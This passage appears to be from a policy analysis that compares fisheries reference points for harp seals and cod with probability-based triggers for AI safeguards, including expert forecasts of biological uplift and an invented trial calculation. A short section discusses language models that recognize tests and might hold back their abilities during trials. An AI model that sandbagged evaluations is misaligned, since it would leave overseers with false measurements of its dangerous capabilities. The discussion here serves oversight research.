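The superforecasters' answers about the capabilities were similar. The safeguards in the last row are closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks, and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Since the epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, a cut of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation.

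Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, in April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them.

A rule requiring safeguards once the median forecast date was two years away would not have triggered any before 2028. A rule tied to the test would have triggered them in April 2025, because the experts had already said that this result would raise the risk to 1.5%. Experts may therefore be more useful for judging what a test result would mean than for predicting when it will occur.

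A follow-up survey revealed a problem even with that use. After o3's result was public, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters nearly the same question about 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was still 0.3%, with no sign of the fivefold increase. The panels were different, and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so individual forecasters may not have been inconsistent. One explanation is that the original experts had read the hypothetical result as a sign of very fast AI progress in general. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026, must think a pass is at most 20% probable, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%.

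The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median of 0.3% doesn't show. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues' main purpose was to have the panel predict the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. These are the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks:

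| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

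Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to master a written virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help people with lab work. A company therefore can't correct for expert bias by assuming that AI will cross every threshold earlier than experts forecast. The correction depends on whether the threshold refers to a test score or to what people can do with the model.

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. Their answers moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so conformity may explain some of the agreement.

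### How well forecasters predicted 2025

The best check on calibration comes from a survey that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time:

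| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
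| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. Across the last two questions, only 65% did. The benchmark figure is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because all the intervals for a question are tested against the same outcome. The hundreds of intervals therefore amount to five tests in a single year, and the result could have been much worse in a different year.

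Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is close to forecasting whether a model will cross a threshold. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both ratings. The median was only 30% for a rise to High on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Such forecasts are usually scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The three medians score 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters are unreliable, but these results give no reason for confidence in them.

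Epoch AI attributes the low biological forecast mainly to respondents underestimating how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the High rating as a precaution, so a respondent could have judged the model's capabilities correctly and still mispredicted the rating. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. A trigger tied to a company's own rating would have the same weaknesses, since the company could assign the rating as a precaution or drop the category.

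Other groups did worse on capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd's own forecast was more optimistic than most, predicting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the actual score was 94% by September.

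Some forecasters instead overestimated how fast AI would advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions in their own scenario of very rapid progress. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the pace of change

A benchmark from 2026 shows how little time a panel may have. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. At launch in March, leading models scored under 1% on games that people could reliably solve, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called it the only general test of its kind that models had not nearly mastered. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored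 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Mowshowitz quotes a score of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup.

The benchmark tests puzzle-solving and doesn't directly measure danger, but a dangerous ability could improve as fast. A panel that met once a year could have missed the entire rise in scores from under 1% to 100%.

A trigger must also specify the test setup, because forecasters who aren't told the setup may be answering different questions. With a reference level of 80%, one of GPT-6.2 Astra's two November scores was above the threshold and the other, from a different setup, was below it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an even larger effect on an earlier model, which scored higher when it could keep its past reasoning and condense that reasoning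 when it grew too long.

### Turning several answers into one probability

Suppose four experts put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, 20%, 40% and 85%. The mean is 37.5% and the median is 30%, and either could be compared with the cutoff for acting. Another possible rule is to act once everyone in the most worried quarter of the panel gives a probability at or above the cutoff. Here that quarter is one expert, who gives 85%.

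| Cutoff | Mean (37.5%) | Median (30%) | Most worried quarter (85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Act | Act | Act |
| 35% | Act | Wait | Act |
| 50% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| 90% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

At a cutoff of 35% or 50%, what happens depends on how the panel's answers are combined, even though the answers themselves stay the same.

If a manager thinks each of the four experts is equally likely to be right, the probability of a crossing is the mean of their answers. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are, so it would stay at 30% if the most worried expert said 41% or 99% instead of 85%. Forecasters sometimes average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 32% here, but a single answer of 0% would then make the result zero.

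The most-worried-quarter rule protects against most experts overlooking the same thing, but it can count the same concern twice. If an official chooses a low cutoff because missing a crossing would be terrible, and then listens only to the most worried experts, the official has allowed for that harm in both the cutoff and the probability.

The differences grow when probabilities are small. Parry and colleagues' outbreak question had a median of 0.3% and an upper quartile of 1%. A 1% cutoff would have triggered action under the most-worried-quarter rule but not under a rule based on the median. The mean can depend on a few people. In a panel of 100, one member who answers 50% adds half a percentage point to the mean, which is more than the 0.3% median.

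Researchers used both main methods, the mean and the median, to combine forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* took the mean of American experts' distributions, weighting each equally. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* took medians, and found that the self-described experts alone had a 6% larger error than the whole crowd when predicting cases two weeks ahead. But the crowd's 90% intervals contained the true number of cases only 69% of the time. Combining forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but does little to correct overconfidence that the whole panel shares.

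### Tying action to a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research already allows the company to act on a forecast, but the company makes that forecast itself. A rule that relied on outside forecasters would have to specify the panel or market, the question, the deadline, how to combine the answers, the probability that triggers action, and the action itself. For example, a developer could promise to add safeguards once a panel gave a mean probability of at least 20% that AI would double novices' success in a laboratory trial within a year.

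People with a stake in the result might manipulate such a rule. If the expert at 85% in the four-person panel said 0% instead, the mean would fall to 16% and the median to 12.5%, and a 20% rule would no longer trigger. A larger panel helps, because one of 77 members can move the mean by at most 1.3 percentage points. In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, anyone who pushes the price away from the evidence gives others a chance to profit by trading against them. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 market forecasts, found that none of 527 entries in a forecasting benchmark reliably beat the market price. But a company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a release could afford to lose a few million manipulating the price in a small market.

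Forecasts of harm also create a circular problem. If forecasters expect the trigger to work, they will predict little harm, and their low forecast will keep the trigger from working. The 2025 study avoided this by asking for the risk both without safeguards (1.25%) and with them (0.4%). An official also needs the difference between these two figures to decide whether the safeguards justify the burden they impose.

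A harder objection is that forecasters have few comparable cases to learn from. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of COVID-19 predictions, notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated and that feedback affects overconfidence, but nobody gets regular feedback on AI-enabled epidemics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away that would record each forecaster's accuracy. It cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

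That reply works for capabilities but much less well for harm. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. Selecting the most accurate forecasters barely changed the estimate, and no evidence yet shows which estimate is closer to the truth. Nardo (2026) likewise argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters' track records are much better on capabilities than on politics, the economy or culture. A trigger that depends on a test result due within a year or two is therefore more reliable than one that depends on the probability of a catastrophe.

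Panels may also update too slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, and asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could complete 3.1-hour tasks with that reliability.

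A rule could require new forecasts after any major result instead of on fixed dates. Forecasters can respond quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out five days after METR's November report on Anthropic and predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of its forecasters had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But the forecasters published the update in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors. A trigger that reacts to one report may also have to be reversed after the next.

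AI systems could also update forecasts daily at little expense. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions and found them much less accurate than expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems have probably caught up since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. Even if the systems are as accurate as the best human forecasters, a developer shouldn't use its own model to forecast whether that model needs stronger safeguards.

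## The seal calculation applied to an AI threshold, and where the comparison fails

A laboratory trial of AI assistance, like a seal survey, produces an estimate with an interval around it. The method behind the 80% probability for harp seals therefore works for a trial too.

### An invented trial

Suppose a study finds that novices who use a certain AI model succeed at a laboratory task 1.6 times as often as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 2.56. This study is fictional. On a logarithmic scale its interval extends equally far in both directions, so a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio fits it, with a standard deviation of ln(1.6)/1.96, or about 0.24. If the researchers had no prior reason to favor one ratio over another, the probability that the true ratio is above a reference level R is

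P(ratio > R) = Φ(ln(1.6/R)/0.24),

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose also that the developer has promised stronger safeguards once this probability reaches a cutoff:

| Reference level | Probability that the true ratio is higher | Safeguards with a 10% cutoff | With a 50% cutoff | With an 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 85% | On | On | On |
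| 1.5 | 61% | On | On | Off |
| 2 | 18% | On | Off | Off |

With a 10% cutoff, the safeguards stay off only if there is at least a 90% probability that the threshold has not been crossed. With an 80% cutoff, they switch on only if there is at least an 80% probability that it has been crossed. This result would switch on the safeguards for any reference level up to 2.18 under the 10% cutoff, but only up to 1.31 under the 80% cutoff.

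A conventional significance test would be a poor substitute for these rules. If the estimate had been 1.55 with the same relative error, the developer could truthfully have reported no statistically significant effect. But the probability of a doubling would still have been 14%, enough to trigger the safeguards under a 10% cutoff.

A study with four times as many participants would have about half the error. If the estimate stayed at 1.6, the interval would narrow to between 1.27 and 2.02, and the three probabilities would become 98%, 70% and 3%. Only one of the nine verdicts would change, allowing a developer that acts at a 10% probability of a doubling to switch its safeguards off. Reaching an 80% probability for the 1.5 level would take about ten times as many participants as the original study.

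In practice, more data would also move the estimate. Judging from the first result, a developer that extended the study to four times its size would have about a 63% chance of being able to drop its safeguards under the 10% rule for a doubling. Under the 80% rule, it would have no safeguards to drop and about a 6% chance of having to add them. Requiring proof of safety therefore encourages a developer to pay for better evidence, while requiring proof of danger discourages it from doing so.

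The same calculation works for the real trial with 153 novices. A bell curve fitted to the interval that Hong and colleagues reported for a typical task gives an 85% probability that AI helped at all, close to the 85.5% they calculated. The probabilities that the effect exceeded the three reference levels are about 63%, 41% and 13%. A 10% cutoff would switch on safeguards at all three levels, a 50% cutoff only at the 1.25 level, and an 80% cutoff at none.

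### The cases side by side

These are the rules from the fisheries and AI cases. The last three AI rules are proposals or examples that nobody has adopted.

| Case | Quantity | Reference level | Probability cutoff | What someone must show | Response | Who decides | Does the response bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harp seals | Number of seals | 4.8 million (70% of K) | 80% | The catch is safe | Smaller quota | Fisheries minister | No |
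| Northern cod | Spawning biomass | 238,000 tonnes (2026 LRP) | Over 50% | The stock is at or below the limit | Lowest possible catches, rebuilding plan | Fisheries minister | The law requires the plan |
| AI safeguards of 2025 | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Described in words | None stated | The model is below the threshold | Stronger safeguards | The company | Under its own policy |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Pace of AI progress | Twice the baseline | None stated | A doubling has happened or is expected | Security research, logs, checks on models | The company | Partly, under its own policy |
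| Cyber harm | Added harm per year | $1 billion | None, since the rule uses an average | Expected harm is above the level | Less access to the model | Nobody yet | No |
| Biological misuse | Increase in attackers' success | A doubling, for example | 10% | A doubling is improbable | Stronger safeguards | Nobody yet | No |
| Forecast trigger | Novices' success in a future trial | A doubling within a year | 20% (panel mean) | A doubling is improbable | Stronger safeguards | The developer, using a panel's forecasts | Only if the developer promises |

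The seal rule has the most explicit probabilities but little legal force. Canada's Fisheries Act sets binding duties for listed stocks, but Lang and colleagues note that the list includes no marine mammals.

Legal force doesn't guarantee recovery either. Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence are on the list, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that they have been in the Critical Zone since 1990 and that their spawning biomass in 2025 was 30% of the LRP. Officials completed the rebuilding plan in 2024, 34 years after the stock entered the zone. VOCM reported that the commercial moratorium was still in force in June 2026.

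Canada also separates the scientists who estimate the number of seals from the minister who sets the quota. The meeting that reviewed the seal strategy in December 2024 included a representative of Nunavut Tunngavik, which represents Inuit, and a retired US government scientist. Anthropic did both jobs itself. Under an earlier version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold, then shared the decision with the board and with a trust that helps oversee the company.

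Anterola and colleagues require proof of safety in their biological rule but proof of danger in their cyber rule, so that one lucky run can't trigger the cyber rule. But a noisy result could just as easily hide a real ability, and the proposal doesn't compare how harmful the two mistakes would be.

### Where the comparison fails

Seal managers track one quantity, the number of animals, and have pup counts going back to 1951. Researchers who study AI assistance disagree about what to measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering computer-based biology problems correctly, compared with novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. Doubling accuracy from 5% to 10% would multiply the odds by only 2.1, which is below that interval.

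All nine rules in the invented example would therefore trigger safeguards after the computer study, but only four would after the laboratory trial, which came out the same month. The probability of a doubling is more than 99% using the computer study and 13% using the laboratory trial, a larger difference than any choice between ordinary cutoffs could make. Results varied even among the computer tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it, while on long written answers about virology the group without AI did slightly better.

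The seal estimate has a similar but smaller weakness, since changing one assumption about the Greenland hunt can move it from 2.9 to 4.9 million. But both figures are counts of seals, whereas nobody has shown how to convert a score on a computer task into a rate of success in a laboratory.

AI results also go out of date much faster than seal estimates. At the recent rate of decline, a five-year-old estimate of the harp seal population would be about a quarter too high. Hong and colleagues tested the leading models of mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of the year, Anthropic had released several models more capable than Opus 4.6.

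#### Mistakes that managers cannot undo

When managers set a seal quota too high, they can cut it, and the population may grow back. A developer can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. Under the cost rule, this difference can greatly change the best cutoff. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month, safeguards would prevent all of it, and unnecessary safeguards do 20 units of harm in total. If the developer notices its mistake after three months and withdraws the model, a miss does 30 units of harm and the best cutoff is 40%. If people have downloaded the model and use it for three years, a miss does 360 units of harm and the best cutoff falls to about 5%.

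But fish stocks don't always recover. Besides the northern Gulf cod, a stock off southern Newfoundland has been in the Critical Zone since 2000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada projected a probability of more than 99% that it would still be below its LRP in 2026. So a low cutoff can make sense for fish too.

The seal strategy's recovery rule has no real counterpart in AI. Fewer seal deaths mean more seals, so cutting the quota changes the quantity that the rule measures. AI safeguards restrict who can use a dangerous ability, but they don't normally remove it, and later models will probably have it too. An AI developer therefore can't plan for its models to return to the safe side of a threshold the way seal managers plan for a stock to return to the Healthy Zone.

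#### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a seal in a survey, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights and found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, although the models rarely mentioned being tested. Evaluators who only read a model's answers could therefore miss that it has recognized a test.

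If a model held back during a trial, the results would be biased in a way that confidence intervals don't account for, though the study does not show that the models hid any dangerous ability. In the invented trial, if the model had held back enough to make the measured ratio 20% too low, the best estimate would be 2.0 instead of 1.6, and the probability of a doubling would be 50% instead of 18%. Anterola and colleagues raise the possibility of holding back for the real trials in which Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

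Fisheries have a milder version of the problem, because some of their data come from people with a stake in the result. When fishers returned fewer cod tags than expected, scientists could drop the recent tagging data because they had other data, such as surveys. An AI developer would likewise need an independent measure of what its model can do.

### Whether the seal rule is worth copying

Events in April 2026 support agreeing on rules in advance. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated corporate network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a program for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricts cyber use anyway, but outsiders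 had no published rule to hold it to.

The wording of a rule also has to match its intent. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, taken "at face value", its threshold for new biological weapons already covered Opus 4.7 and many other models. It called this a very literal reading that didn't reflect the risk it had in mind, and changed the definition the following month. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but it made the change after models had met the original wording, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or doing what was convenient. Canada's managers have changed reference levels too, but they publish the old and new levels with the probabilities, so critics can calculate how much of a stock's new status comes from the change.

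The seal strategy also has a second trigger well above the limit, at 50% of the reference abundance, where the recovery rule becomes stricter and officials would start work on a rebuilding plan. An AI developer could likewise start building safeguards once a 25% increase in novices' success was more likely than not, and switch them on once a doubling was 10% probable. The invented trial would trigger both steps. The larger version, with the same estimate, would trigger only the first, so the developer would have safeguards ready without yet restricting anyone. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this, but without stated probabilities.

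One good reason not to copy the seal rule is that it has had few real tests, because weak demand has kept the hunt far below the advised levels for years. Another is that the stated probabilities can give a false sense of rigor. Two versions of the strategy, both with an 80% cutoff, produced catches of zero and 253,000 seals from the same estimate. An AI developer could similarly advertise a strict cutoff, then choose a reference level or laboratory task that made it easy to meet.

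A false sense of rigor could do more damage in AI than in sealing. An 18% probability of a doubling is less precise than it looks, because it depends on one task, one group of novices and the assumption that the test showed the model's full ability. A company could cite the figure to overrule biologists whose concerns don't fit the calculation. Someone who thinks the measurements are this poor could reasonably prefer a rule without numbers, such as applying strong safeguards to every leading model by default.

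That is a strong objection to running the whole seal calculation on AI, but a weaker one to publishing cutoffs, agreeing on responses in advance and preparing before the limit is reached. A company with a default rule still has to decide what evidence would justify an exception, and a stated cutoff would make that decision easier to check. The objection also leaves out that Canada doesn't use its 80% recovery rule for every seal stock. To qualify as "data rich", a stock needs at least three population estimates within 15 years, the latest no more than five years old, plus enough information on births, deaths or ages to assess it. The last harp seal survey was in March 2022, so without another by March 2027 even harp seals might stop qualifying. A new AI model, with perhaps one trial of an older model as evidence, would fall far short of that standard.

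### The rule for stocks with poor data

For seal stocks that don't qualify, Canada uses the US limit on deaths caused by people, called potential biological removal. It needs only one population estimate:

limit = N_min × ½R_max × F_R.

N_min is a cautious population estimate, usually the 20th percentile. R_max is the population's maximum growth rate, by default 12% a year for seals and 4% for whales and dolphins. F_R, the recovery factor, is a safety factor between 0 and 1 that leaves some of the population's growth for recovery and allows for possible errors in the other two numbers.

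Suppose a survey estimates that a stock has 10,000 seals, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. The 20th percentile is about 7,140. Half the default growth rate is 6%, which gives 429 deaths a year before the safety factor. Under the revised guidelines from Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the limit then depends on what else scientists know:

| What scientists know about the stock | Safety factor | Yearly limit on deaths |
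|---|---|---|
| It is above 70% of K | 1 | 429 |
| Its share of K is unknown, but it is stable or growing | 0.5 | 214 |
| Its share of K and its trend are both unknown | 0.25 | 107 |
| It is below 30% of K, or endangered | 0.1 | 43 |
| It is critically endangered | 0 | 0 |

These figures use the default growth rate. If nobody knows the stock's trend or its share of K, halving the survey error raises the limit from 107 to only 127, while learning that the stock is above 70% of K raises it to 429. The safety factor therefore lowers the limit far more than using the 20th percentile does.

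Lang and colleagues recommend not using a population estimate in the formula once the estimate is more than ten years old, which is two survey cycles. The limit then becomes unknown, which they stress is different from zero.

#### What an AI version could look like

The closest existing counterpart to the seal formula is a threshold on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Like the seal formula, these rules need only one number, and a regulator can apply them before anyone has tested the model.

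But the computing power used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes more lenient as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with one-ninth of the computing power. The limit would need regular updates for the same reason that seal estimates expire.

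A closer equivalent would start from a test result. Since the danger in AI lies above the reference level, the cautious figure is the 80th percentile instead of the 20th. In the invented trial that is 1.96, just short of a doubling. Growth has to enter the formula differently too. It lets seal managers allow more deaths, but it gives an AI developer less room, because the next version of the model will probably be more capable. Safeguards could therefore switch on when

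80th percentile × growth before the next test × allowance for missed ability ≥ R.

With R at 2, allowing for just 10% growth raises the figure from 1.96 to 2.15, which triggers the safeguards. Then adding a further 25% for ability the test missed raises it to 2.69.

The 25% is only an illustration, and a realistic allowance might have to be larger. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on the simulated cyberattack, with no sign of a plateau, when evaluators let models process ten times as much text. Developers could base the allowance on how often better testing has raised the scores of their earlier models. It would still have weaker support than the seal formula, which the American scientist P.R. Wade tested in simulations published in 1998. Nobody has a comparable simulation of how people misuse AI.

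AI test results would also have to expire much sooner than seal estimates. Canada lets a seal estimate stand for about ten years, in which time a population growing by 12% a year would triple. The length of task that leading AI models can complete has recently doubled about every three and a half months, so it triples in less than six. If a test result also expired after the time it takes to triple, it would last about half a year. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial would have expired around the time Hong and colleagues published them.

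The seal formula sets a limit on deaths rather than classifying a stock as safe or unsafe. An AI version could similarly limit access, for example by allowing only vetted laboratories to use a model until better evidence was available. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes something similar. It argues that existing thresholds set out what developers should do as capability rises but give little guidance on who may obtain that capability, and it would use the same thresholds and tests to sort access into tiers.

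Canada's treatment of expired estimates would be a poor guide for AI rules. If an expired estimate leaves the seal limit unknown, managers have no number to enforce. An AI rule could instead treat a model as having crossed the threshold once its test expires, so a developer that stopped testing would have to keep its strongest safeguards on.
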